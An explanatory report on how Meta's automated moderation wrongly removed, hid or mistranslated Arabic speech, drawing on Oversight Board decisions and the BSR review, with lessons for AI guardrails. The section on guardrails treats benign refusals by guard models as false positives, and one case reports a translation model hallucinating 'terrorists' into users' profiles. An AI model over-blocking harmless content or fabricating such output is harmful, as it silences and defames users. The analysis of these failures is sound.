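# Wrongful moderation of Arabic speech and its lessons for AI guardrails

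## How does automated moderation work, and what counts as an error?

Content moderation is how a platform enforces its rules on what users may post. The company looks for posts that break the rules and removes them, hides them or shows them to fewer people. Human reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that other users had reported. By 2024, machines made most of the decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is an independent body of human rights experts that can overturn decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Users of those two platforms post hundreds of billions of items in three months, so even rare mistakes can affect a great many people.

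Arabic speakers have long complained of such mistakes. In 2022 the consultancy BSR, which Meta had hired to review its conduct during the Israeli-Palestinian violence of May 2021, found that Meta wrongly enforced its rules against Arabic content more often, per user, than against Hebrew content. Companies that build AI models now place similar filters around their products, and the same mistakes could happen there.

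### Arabic as people write it

Arabic includes one formal standard and many spoken dialects. Modern Standard Arabic is the language of news, official business and schooling across the Arab world, while most people use dialects when they talk or write informally online. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of Arabic language technology, treats the dialects as distinct varieties, with constructions that the standard lacks. The dialects also have no fixed spelling, and *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) notes that one dialect word can appear in more than 25 written forms. For example, the word for "heart" is *qalb* in the standard, but people in Beirut replace the *q* with a catch in the throat, and a writer there may spell the word as it sounds or keep the *q*. Arabic writing also usually leaves out short vowels, so different words can look identical.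 People also write in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters and digits, where the Beirut word might appear as "2alb". *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) reports that Arabizi goes back to devices that handled Arabic script badly, and that people still use it, without a standard spelling, now that Arabic keyboards are everywhere. In *Content moderation trends in the MENA region*, Aspen and Singh (2021) point out that developers have trained language tools mainly on the formal standard, and this mismatch with how people write online is one source of error.

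### One post, from upload to appeal

In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, had targeted the hospital. Meta's systems removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision describes what happened to the post in unusual detail, and other cases illustrate the checks that had no recorded role in this one.

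The crudest check is a blocklist, which software uses to flag or hide posts containing forbidden words or hashtags, regardless of what the writer meant. In May 2021 an employee in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a blocklist after copying terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's search results stopped showing the hashtag, even though, as BSR observed, people had been using it widely to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

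Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* page sets out its Dangerous Organizations policy (DOI in the company's documents), which forbids users to glorify, support or represent listed groups and people. A US government list matters here because the strictest tier of Meta's list includes those that the United States has designated as terrorist. Users may report on these groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but they must make their intent clear. If the intent is ambiguous, Meta removes the post by default.

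A second check compares pictures and videos with stored copies. Meta calls its stores Media Matching Service banks, and the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision describes how they work. A human reviewer picks an item for the bank. For banks under the Dangerous Organizations policy, a second reviewer must agree. Software then converts the item into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and looks for the same hash in other posts. When it finds a match, it may delete the post, add a warning screen or leave the post alone, depending on how engineers have set up that bank. Similarity matching in general also catches near-copies, as the trade body TSPA's *Common Automation Models* explains, so it can catch a slightly cropped image.

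A bank repeats human errors quickly and automatically. In the Colombian case, reviewers mistakenly banked a cartoon of police officers beating a man, though it broke no rule. One user's copy had been on Facebook for 16 months when the system matched and removed it. Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

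A classifier triggered the removal of the Al-Shifa video. Developers train such a program on examples that people have labeled, and it gives each new post a score that estimates how likely the post is to break a particular rule. A separate system then uses the score to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The action depends on thresholds. The system may remove a post outright if the score indicates that a violation is almost certain, and it sends less certain cases to reviewers, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020).

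Companies can change their classifiers' thresholds. After the attacks that Hamas led on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the threshold for removing violent and graphic content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. It expected to miss fewer violations and accepted that it would remove more harmless posts. The record doesn't settle whether the lower threshold caused the Al-Shifa removal. Meta told the Board that its classifiers had shown "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. The use of Arabic didn't cause the removal, since the rule concerned visible internal organs in the footage.

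No one reviewed the post before it was removed. If its score had sent it to reviewers, it would have joined a queue that Meta (2024) says it orders by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. The reviewers' decisions then serve as training data, which improves the classifier but also passes on any mistakes the reviewers make.

The user appealed. An automated system rejected the appeal based on the classifier's score, so the review relied on the same kind of measurement as the original decision. Meta changed its position only after the Oversight Board selected the case. It then concluded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, and that the post should have stayed up regardless because the user was raising awareness. Meta restored the post behind a warning screen, limited it to adults, and kept it out of recommendations. The Board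 accepted the warning screen but objected to excluding the post from recommendations, which reduced its reach without sufficient reason.

Reduced visibility of this kind is harder to contest than removal because users may not know about it. BSR reported that, at the time of its review, Meta told users when their accounts had become harder to find by search but not when it ranked their posts lower in other people's feeds.

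Removals also add strikes to a user's account. On Facebook, a first strike usually brings only a warning. The seventh brings a one-day ban on posting and the tenth a 30-day ban, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, and users who violate the Dangerous Organizations policy can lose access to live video and advertising from the first strike. Strikes expire after a year. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) decision, the posting bans do not apply on Instagram, but users on either platform will lose their accounts after enough strikes. A successful appeal removes the strike, but people who never appeal keep theirs even if the removal was a mistake. BSR counted these "false" strikes among the main problems of May 2021, particularly for journalists and activists. Meta took some account of this in the autumn of 2023, when it withheld strikes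 for content removed automatically through its matching banks.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to more advanced AI systems. The new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. Users can still appeal, and people will still make the final decision on appeals over lost accounts. However, a system can cover a language without being accurate in it, and the announcement gives no accuracy figures for Arabic.

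### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever the check, a post is either harmless or violating, and the system either acts on it or leaves it alone.

| | System acts | System leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless post | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |
| Violating post | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |

Reviewers of platforms call false positives over-enforcement and false negatives under-enforcement. Three rates can be calculated from the table, and arguments about moderation often go wrong because people quote one as if it were another.

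- The false-positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the share of harmless posts that the system acts on: it tells a user who keeps the rules how likely any one post is to be hit, and it tells the platform how much legitimate speech its filter costs.
- The false discovery rate, FP/(FP+TP), is the share of the system's actions that hit harmless posts: it tells a user whose post has just vanished how likely that is to be a mistake, and it tells the platform how far it can trust its own removals.
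- The miss rate, FN/(FN+TP), is the share of violating posts that stay up: it tells a user how much of the abuse and incitement still gets through, and it tells the platform how much of the job remains undone.

Suppose users post a million items, of which 10,000 break the rules. The system removes 9,000 items, 8,100 of them rightly and 900 wrongly. The false-positive rate is 900 out of 990,000, or about 0.09%. The false discovery rate is 900 out of 9,000, or 10%. The miss rate is 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%. If the platform lowers the threshold so that the system removes 12,000 items, 9,000 rightly and 3,000 wrongly, the miss rate falls to 10%, but the false-positive rate rises to about 0.3% and the false discovery rate to 25%. The system catches 900 more violations but also removes 2,100 more harmless posts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the violations are and who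 wrote the harmless posts, and can't be reduced to a formula. Under the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards endorsed by the digital rights group EFF, companies should automate only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the accuracy of the process, but the principles don't specify a level.

The numbers before the change roughly match what Meta reports for its platforms as a whole. In the third quarter of 2025, about one removal in ten was a mistake, and mistaken removals made up less than one in a thousand of all items posted, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The first figure is a false discovery rate. The second is close to a false-positive rate, but Meta divides by all content instead of only harmless content, which makes little difference because so much of the content is harmless. Meta prefers to publish precision, the share of removals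 that were correct, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about 9% and 8% of removals were wrong.

These are worldwide averages that aren't broken down by language, and the categories with the most items dominate them. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items in a quarter but on fewer than ten million items for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). The rate for Arabic political posts could be much worse than the average, or better.

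Precision is easier for a company to estimate than the false-positive rate or the miss rate, because it requires only a sample of the posts the company has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label such a sample again, with a third person settling disagreements. The other two rates require a sample of the posts the system left alone, a much larger set in which violations are scarce and hard to find. BSR found that this was why Meta had no specific metric for under-enforcement. Comparing two groups of speakers is even harder, because their posts may break the rules at different rates.

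For Meta, a false positive is a removed post that complied with the company's rules. If a rule is too broad, a harmless post can break it, and removing that post counts as correct. For example, the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", has several meanings, many of which convey no approval of violence. The Oversight Board judged that Meta's approach to the word was overbroad and led to needless removals. A classifier that applied that approach exactly would have made no errors by Meta's count. Company error figures therefore measure how accurately the rules are applied, and may undercount the harmless Arabic posts that are removed.

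### Guardrails, guard models and agents

A guardrail is any check that can stop an AI system's input, output or action. Guardrails include refusals trained into the model itself, as when a chatbot declines to answer a question about explosives. They also include guard models, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model works much like a moderation classifier. It scores a piece of text, and the surrounding system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. A trained refusal has no threshold that an operator can simply adjust, but the model still either answers or refuses, so the four outcomes apply. A harmless prompt that the system refuses is a false positive. The share of harmless prompts it refuses, called the benign refusal rate, is its false-positive rate.

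An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, email or code. Guardrails can check the user's request, the material the agent fetches, and the agent's next action. If someone asks an agent to summarize the morning's Arabic news and a guard model wrongly blocks one article, the summary may simply omit it.

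## Which Arabic posts were wrongly removed, and what went wrong?

Most well-documented cases come from Meta, partly because its Oversight Board publishes its reasoning and Meta hired BSR to examine its conduct. Companies that reveal less may make just as many mistakes. In some cases, Meta hid or mistranslated harmless content instead of removing it.

### The #AlAqsa hashtag, May 2021

On May 7, 2021, Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem during prayers, and protesters clashed with police the next day. On May 11, as rockets and airstrikes continued, users reported that Instagram was blocking #AlAqsa. Meta began looking for the cause and published an explanation on May 12, according to the timeline in BSR's review.

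In its apology, Facebook said it had confused Islam's third-holiest site with a terrorist group, according to *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press investigation carried by MPR News. That wording doesn't make clear whether software or a person was confused. BSR traced the error to the outsourced employee who had copied terms from a US Treasury list into the blocklist.

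The two errors need different repairs. Engineers can retrain a program that misidentifies a mosque as a militia, but in this case the software applied the blocklist correctly, and no one had caught the bad entry. BSR blamed a lack of oversight and recommended that Meta vet new blocklist entries and have its own employees approve any keyword that outsourced staff add.

Some content disappeared that month because of a technical fault rather than a moderation error. On May 5 and 6, the fault stopped Instagram users around the world from posting stories that re-shared other people's posts. Someone in Jerusalem whose story failed to appear could easily have mistaken the fault for censorship.

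### The word *shaheed*

Arabic speakers use *shaheed* for people who die in war, accidents or attacks, or while performing a religious duty, and some families use it as a name. Under its Dangerous Organizations policy, Meta removed posts that used the word to refer to someone on the company's list, because it treated this use as praise. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the rule did not cover the word on its own or its use for anyone else.

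Meta did not apply the policy's usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to *shaheed*, and it did not disclose this in its public rules. Each removal also brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension faster than an ordinary one. According to the Oversight Board's March 2024 advisory opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

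The Board gave examples of posts that the rule would remove. A government might announce a listed person's death and use *shaheed* as an honorific. A human rights activist might describe how a state executed a listed person without trial. A resident might complain about the condition of a local road named after a listed person, with *shaheed* in the road's name. Meta conceded that it had been removing speech that carried no risk of harm, particularly from Arabic speakers.

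The rule also seems to have been applied to posts about people who were on no list. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) describes two such posts. Cristiano, a Utrecht University researcher, wrote the study for 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that collects users' complaints and takes them to Meta. In one post, a man mourned his mother, who he said had died when Israel struck his relatives' homes in Deir al-Balah, in Gaza. He recalled being told to say goodbye to her in "the martyrs' tent". In the other, a user said goodbye to "martyr" Sameh Aqtash, who was killed near the West Bank town of Hawara in February 2023. Cristiano writes that Israeli settlers shot Aqtash, who had recently returned from earthquake relief work in Turkey and had no ties to a listed group.

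If neither of the dead was on Meta's list, these removals broke Meta's own rule. The Board had warned that banning a word outright discourages moderators from looking at who the word refers to. Meta's error figures would include the removal of the tribute to the mother, but not the removal of the complaint about the road.

Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020, well before changing it, but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas led the attacks of October 7, and it delayed publication to study how people were using the word in the new war. Researchers examined more than 12,000 public posts and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties in Gaza without mentioning any listed group or person. But the researchers could see only posts that were still online,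 so they missed any that Meta had already removed as praise. Meta, which could also see the removed posts, told the Board that the crisis had not changed how people used or understood the word.

The Board advised Meta to stop treating the word as a violation in itself. Meta would remove a post that called a listed person *shaheed* if the post broke another rule, for instance by glorifying the person's violence, or if it contained one of three signals:

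- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to carry or use a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack

Even then, users could still report on, discuss or condemn the person.

Some members of the Board disagreed because terrorist organizations do use the word to glorify people who commit violence, which can encourage others to join them. They thought this danger justified the ban even though it restricted free expression. Other dissenters argued that no one had adequate data on either the harm or the wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. CyberWell, a group that campaigns against antisemitism online, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the looser rule could lead to real-world harm. The majority replied that no research had shown the word to cause violence, although in individual cases a desire for martyrdom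 had been linked to violent acts. Outsiders cannot easily answer the dissenters' complaint about missing data, since only Meta could have counted the harmless posts it removed.

Meta then tested the proposed rule on a sample of real posts from countries where people often use the word. It had wanted six signals of violence, including military language and references to looting. In the test, the Board's three signals, together with the existing rules, appeared to catch the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. On July 2, 2024, Meta committed to the change in full. It declined the Board's request to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language.

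Reports of wrongful removals fell afterwards. Cristiano found 17 cases involving *shaheed* among 3,520 complaints from 2021 to 2025, and judged that Meta had acted wrongly in 12 of them. None of the 17 dates from July 2024 or later. At the earlier pace, there would have been about seven more by the end of 2025, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance if people kept complaining at the same rate. But the count is uncertain, because users choose whether to complain, and fewer than a fifth of the complaints included a screenshot of the post, so the word may have appeared in others.

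Another case in the same study casts some doubt on the drop to zero. In April 2025 the outlet Ramallah News posted about the funeral of a man killed during an Israeli military operation in Nablus, and the study's translation of the post calls him a "martyr". Meta removed the post and restored it on appeal. But Cristiano treats this as a case about news reporting, and something other than the word "martyr" may have triggered the removal.

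The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a second measure, the daily number of posts containing *shaheed* among those with more than 50,000 views. This number was 19.5% higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. Meta may have stopped removing these posts, but the increase could also be because more people died or the news covered more deaths. The measure also leaves out posts by ordinary users that reach only a few hundred people.

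Meta continued to mistake reports about listed groups for support after it changed its rule for one word. In October 2024 a journalist quoted Naim Qassem, the new leader of Hezbollah, on the terms for a ceasefire. In April 2025 the same journalist quoted a Hamas statement about a proposed deal. According to Cristiano, both posts clearly attributed the words, and Meta removed both under its Dangerous Organizations policy before restoring them. Restoring a post may do little to help a journalist, because the news is old by then.

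Images can cause the same problem. In 2017 an Emirati journalist mocked Hezbollah's popularity with part of the political left by posting an image of its then leader, Hassan Nasrallah, with a rainbow Pride flag laid over it. Facebook had told its moderators to remove most images showing the faces of known terrorist leaders, and they removed this one. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues recount the case in a 2019 paper for EFF and two human rights groups, the Syrian Archive and Witness.

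### Comment filters, October 2023

After the October 7 attacks, hateful comments on Instagram rose five- to tenfold in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its classifier rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. It cut that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories only. US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited these figures from the Journal in a December 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that asked about the suppression of Palestinian content.

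Meta said the first cut had worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt but not in the Palestinian territories. A spokesperson told the Journal that more comments there broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and some of its employees were angry. "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment," one wrote in an internal forum for Muslim staff, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments*, an excerpt posted by Newley, one of the Journal's reporters.

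Meta and its critics had different ideas of equal treatment. Meta wanted to leave roughly the same amount of abuse visible in each place, while its critics wanted the same standard of proof for each comment. When abuse is more common in one place than another, a company usually can't do both. Meta's choice hurt Palestinians who had written nothing hateful. If the classifier's scores were accurate, three out of four comments that scored exactly 25% were harmless.

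The scores may have been inaccurate. The Journal reported that Meta's automated tools had struggled to parse Palestinian Arabic. A classifier that misreads a dialect can give high scores to harmless comments in that dialect, and a lower threshold then hides more of them. If Meta also used the classifier to estimate how much abuse remained, the same errors could have made Palestinian comments look more hateful than they were. Meta didn't say in its public explanation how it had counted the violations, so it's unclear whether this happened.

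The effect of lowering the threshold to 25% is hard to isolate. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documented 1,050 cases of suppressed content in October and November 2023, and all but one involved peaceful support for Palestine. Most of the posts were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, so the problem extended well beyond Arabic. But Human Rights Watch collected the cases by asking the public for complaints, and it cautions that they may not reflect the overall pattern. They also don't show how many comments the lower threshold wrongly hid.

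Cristiano compared complaints before and after October 13, 2023, when Meta announced that it was also lowering the threshold at which it stopped recommending borderline posts. The share of appeals that ended in restoration rose from 24% to 30%, which Cristiano attributes to the more sensitive filters. More careful handling of appeals during a closely watched war could also explain the increase.

### The "Palestinian terrorists" translation

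In the same weeks, Instagram mistranslated some users' profiles that contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and *alhamdulillah*, an everyday Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". According to Warren's letter, Instagram's automatic English translation of one profile read "praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom".

Meta declared a "site event", its term for a problem that needs immediate repair. An investigation blamed hallucinations by a machine learning system, according to internal documents described by the Journal and quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s moderators can’t agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023). A hallucination is output that the input doesn't support. In this case, the system added references to terrorists and fighting. Meta apologized.

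The immediate harm of the mistranslation was that English-speaking readers saw users apparently praising terrorists. No one reported that it led to a removal, but it could have. The Associated Press reported in 2021, from internal Facebook documents, that moderators handling Middle Eastern content at times relied on Google Translate. A moderator who saw only the English version of such a profile could reasonably have concluded that it broke the Dangerous Organizations policy.

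### The hospital and hostage videos, December 2023

The Oversight Board chose two removals from the war for its first expedited decisions. One was the Al-Shifa Hospital video discussed above. The user who posted it told the Board that the removal was biased against the suffering of Palestinians. The other was a post supporting Israel, which Meta's systems had also removed. Meta restored each post only after the Board took an interest.

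JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023) quotes the Board blaming the Al-Shifa removal partly on insufficient human oversight. The Board also noted that Meta's software did not appear to be set up to put a warning screen on a graphic video when the caption condemned the violence. A warning screen would have been the best response, but the software could only remove the video or leave it alone. After restoring the post, Meta used a matching bank, which can spread a correction as efficiently as a mistake. It added a copy of the video to the bank so that its software would leave identical videos up behind a warning screen.

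The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerns a video posted on Facebook about a week after the October 7 attacks. It showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch the video to understand the horror of that day. Meta had already put a copy of the video in a matching bank, and its systems removed the post.

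The software had identified the video correctly. Meta's policy banned footage of the moment of a designated attack if victims were visible, even when the user was condemning the attack. Meta wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and feared that people would use such videos to celebrate Hamas. The Board thought the ban reasonable at first. But hostages' families soon began sharing the videos to campaign for the hostages' release, so the rule was now blocking posts by some of the people it was supposed to protect. The Israeli government and news organizations also began using the videos to counter denials of the attack.

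Meta was slow to make an exception. Around October 20 it began to allow the videos, behind a warning screen, from accounts in its cross-check program, which gives selected users an extra human review before Meta removes their posts. It extended the exception to everyone on November 16, but only for new posts, and did not announce it until December 5. The Board said Meta should have moved faster. It also objected to the use of cross-check. Meta had described the program as a way to prevent mistakes, but for almost four weeks used it to apply a more permissive rule to selected accounts.

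According to the two decisions, Meta had also lowered the removal thresholds for its hate speech, incitement and bullying classifiers, in addition to the one for graphic violence. These lower thresholds applied to both Israel and Gaza, unlike the 25% threshold for hiding comments, which applied only to the Palestinian territories. Meta called the measures temporary but had not reversed them by December 11, 2023.

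Meta was withholding strikes for matching-bank removals, so the person who posted the hostage video received none. The Oversight Board praised this approach but said it was not enough to protect people's ability to share evidence of possible human rights abuses. A waived strike does not put the footage back online. As the Board described it, the waiver also did not cover removals by classifiers, so it would not have protected the person who posted the Al-Shifa video.

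### Syrian war footage on YouTube

Automated filters at Meta and other companies had been removing evidence of war for years before that. During the Syrian civil war, activists formed local media groups that filmed protests and attacks and published the videos on YouTube, often because established media would not show them. YouTube terminated thousands of Syrian channels after machine learning software flagged them, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues. The terminated channels included those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, the Violation Documentation Center and the Aleppo Media Center.

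Al Jaloud and colleagues explain that a company might train such a filter on videos it considers extremist, such as those made by the Islamic State. A witness's recording of an airstrike may show many of the same things as a propaganda film from the same war, including weapons, explosions and bodies. The difference is often who made the video and why, which may not be clear from the pictures alone.

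By May 2019, at least 206,077 videos documenting human rights violations had become unavailable on YouTube. The total covers the years since 2011 and doesn't separate automated removals from other causes. The lost videos included 381 of airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. One of the lost videos, from August 2012, showed Syrian government forces shelling a hospital in the town of Tafas with patients and staff inside. Videos from Yemen also disappeared, including one of the 2016 bombing of a large hall in the capital, Sanaa.

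Appeals offer less protection in a war zone because the person who uploaded a video may be dead, in prison or without access to email. Getting the video back is then nearly impossible. The Syrian Archive works with documentation groups and platforms to recover what it can. Removals can also deprive courts of evidence. When the International Criminal Court sought the arrest of the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli in 2017, it relied largely on videos posted to social media, and their transcripts, for seven of the incidents in the warrant.

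One company's error can also spread to others through a shared database. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube created it in 2016 to hold hashes of "terrorist" images, and smaller platforms use it too. If one company wrongly adds a picture's hash, several others may block the picture. Al Jaloud and colleagues complained that human rights groups could not inspect the database and so could not find such errors in advance.

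### Where the errors came from

A more accurate classifier would have prevented only some of these mistakes, since several began with a careless list entry or an overly broad rule. The table lists the Al-Shifa removal as a classifier error because Meta never established whether the lower threshold caused it.

| Type of failure | Case | How the error arose | Would a more accurate classifier have helped? |
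|---|---|---|---|
| List | #AlAqsa | A contractor copied a term, and no one caught it | No: the blocklist caused the error |
| Word rule | *Shaheed* | Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to a listed person | Only where the post was about someone not on the list |
| Threshold | Hidden comments | Meta acted on weaker evidence, and on the weakest in the Palestinian territories | Yes, though some harmless comments would still have been hidden |
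| Translation | Instagram profiles | A translation system added "terrorists" | No: a separate system failed |
| Matching | Hostage video | The bank enforced a rule that had no exception for condemnation | No: the match was correct |
| Classifier | Al-Shifa video, Syrian footage | Software flagged footage of violence without recognizing why people had shared it | Yes, if it could also take account of captions and context |

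## What did the independent review of Meta find, and was it bias?

In September 2021 the Oversight Board called for an independent review of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including when it used automation. The Board wanted a reviewer with no ties to either side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, who would look at the treatment of Palestinian and pro-Palestinian posts and at incitement to violence against anyone. Meta hired BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which has more than 300 member companies. Meta (2022) says it was already planning a review when the Board made its request.

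BSR began work that month and finished in April 2022. Meta had promised to publish the results in the first quarter of that year, and in August more than a dozen civil society groups protested the delay, according to The Intercept (2022). The review came out in September 2022.

### What BSR could see

BSR had access that outside researchers lack. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected in Israel, the Palestinian territories and elsewhere. Meta also gave it internal data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation decisions, made by both people and software.

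The review covered only the events of May 2021 on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta ordered a rapid review instead of a full human rights assessment so that work could start quickly. BSR published no error rates because it judged that Meta's data did not meet the standard for detailed disclosure. The review therefore shows that Arabic fared worse than Hebrew, but not by how much.

BSR also had no "ground truth", or established standard, for how much content Meta should have acted on. Setting one would have required knowing how many posts broke the rules. Data on how common violations were existed for whole markets, such as all Arabic content, but not for Israel or the Palestinian territories separately. BSR could therefore identify mistakes but could not determine the correct removal rate in either language.

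BSR warned readers not to treat its conclusions as an audit. They hold only if the information that Meta and others supplied was accurate and complete.

### What went wrong in May 2021

BSR found that Meta over-enforced its rules on Arabic content more than on Hebrew content per user, after accounting for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Over-enforcement here includes wrongly applied account penalties as well as wrongly removed posts.

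Meta also detected possible violations proactively, without waiting for users to report them, at significantly higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR said the likely reasons were that Meta's rules incorporated US terrorist designations and that the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR compared mistakes and detection but published no overall removal rate for either language. Its findings are therefore narrower than The Intercept's summary, which said the review found that Meta had deleted Arabic posts about the violence at a far greater rate than Hebrew ones.

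Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up. BSR attributed this largely to the missing classifier and to the departure of Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the violence. The finding about Hebrew is less certain than the one about Arabic, because Meta had no metric for under-enforcement and BSR had to rely on internal documents and interviews.

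Meta removed too much and too little in both Arabic and Hebrew. It wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts and wrongly restricted some of those accounts. It also left up Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis or praised Hamas, including some from Palestinian political authorities. The caseload rose as much as tenfold on the busiest days, and Meta's staff told BSR they had too few reviewers in both languages.

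The "false" strikes that followed wrongful removals could make an account harder to find or push its posts down in other people's feeds, and they stayed in place if the user did not appeal. But these strikes may not explain every complaint about lost reach. As an emergency measure, Meta also reduced the visibility of all repeatedly re-shared content in Israel and the Palestinian territories, whatever its message. Because Meta did not tell users when it ranked their posts lower, users could not tell whether they had been penalized or were affected by the general measure.

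Some journalists and academics lost their WhatsApp accounts when the company acted against groups run by designated terrorist organizations. BSR considered the action against the groups correct and the loss of the accounts unintentional. WhatsApp restored the accounts when it learned of the mistake. People BSR interviewed also described right-wing Israelis using WhatsApp to organize attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis.

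BSR praised Meta for setting up a crisis team and for overturning mistakes on appeal, but concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, their political participation and their right to equal treatment. Meta published its response alongside the review, with a footnote saying it did not admit or accept any of the findings.

### Intentional and unintentional bias

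The Oversight Board had asked about bias without defining it. BSR distinguished two kinds. Bias is intentional if a company deliberately treats some people differently. It is unintentional if a policy looks neutral, or exists for legal reasons, but affects some people differently.

BSR found "various instances of unintentional bias" that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no intentional bias. In its interviews and data, it found no racial, ethnic, national or religious hostility in the teams responsible, and no attempt to benefit or harm a particular group.

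The evidence for unintentional bias is stronger than the evidence against intentional bias. Moderation records can show unequal effects but may not show hostile motives, and employees are unlikely to admit such motives to consultants their employer hired. BSR found no hostility, which suggests that it was not widespread or open but does not rule it out.

Sissons (2022), Meta's director of human rights, wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* that BSR had found no intentional bias but some unintentional effects on Palestinian and Arab communities. The summary left out BSR's finding that there was more over-enforcement per user for Arabic content than for Hebrew content.

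Part of the unintentional bias came from the moderation system. BSR thought Arabic posts might have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, and that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Reviewers of Hebrew posts were much more likely to know the language and the local context.

The other part came from terrorist lists. US law forbids American companies from giving "material support" to foreign organizations the government has designated as terrorist. BSR observed that governments' terrorist lists around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. A rule based on such lists, like Meta's Dangerous Organizations policy, will therefore affect Arabic speakers more often, even if moderators apply it perfectly.

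Meta's policy on listed groups especially affected Palestinians because Hamas, a listed group, governed Gaza, and some Palestinian political candidates had ties to listed groups. The policy had no exception for praise of how a listed group governed, so a Gazan who praised the local authorities for repairing a road could break the rule, while an Israeli could praise the Israeli government freely. The policy also carried heavier penalties than most others, and Palestinians faced them both when they broke the rule and when Meta wrongly decided they had.

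Civil society groups told BSR that Meta's list left out some violent Israeli extremist groups. BSR said that leaving out known Israeli groups and individuals might amount to discrimination, though it did not think the list needed equal numbers of Israeli and Palestinian groups.

### How much does the law require?

The argument about lists excuses Meta only where US law leaves the company no choice. Meta has to obey that law, but it chooses how to interpret it and how far to go beyond it. The Intercept reported that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, had called Meta's claim of a legal obligation a "fiction". Legal scholars who share this view argue that the law covers material support, such as money or services, and hardly applies to political speech by a company's users.

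BSR took no position on whether Meta was complying with the law. It asked Meta to explain publicly how it understood its obligations and to fund public research on the question. Meta agreed in part to the first request and refused the second, saying it did not pay for legal guidance for other companies. It said it relied on its lawyers and the authorities that administer sanctions.

Meta's later changes suggest that its earlier rules were stricter than the law required. In August 2023 it began allowing more social and political discussion of listed groups, according to Cristiano, and in July 2024 it stopped treating *shaheed* as a violation in itself. Meta had said any changes would comply with its legal obligations, so its lawyers presumably accepted both. The remaining restrictions may still be legally necessary, but outsiders can't check this without seeing Meta's legal reasoning.

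### The charge of intentional erasure

7amleh, Human Rights Watch and dozens of other groups welcomed most of the review but rejected its conclusion about intent. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch, they said they had been telling Meta about the unequal effects for years. They argued that even if the bias began unintentionally, it became intentional once Meta knew about it and failed to take appropriate action.

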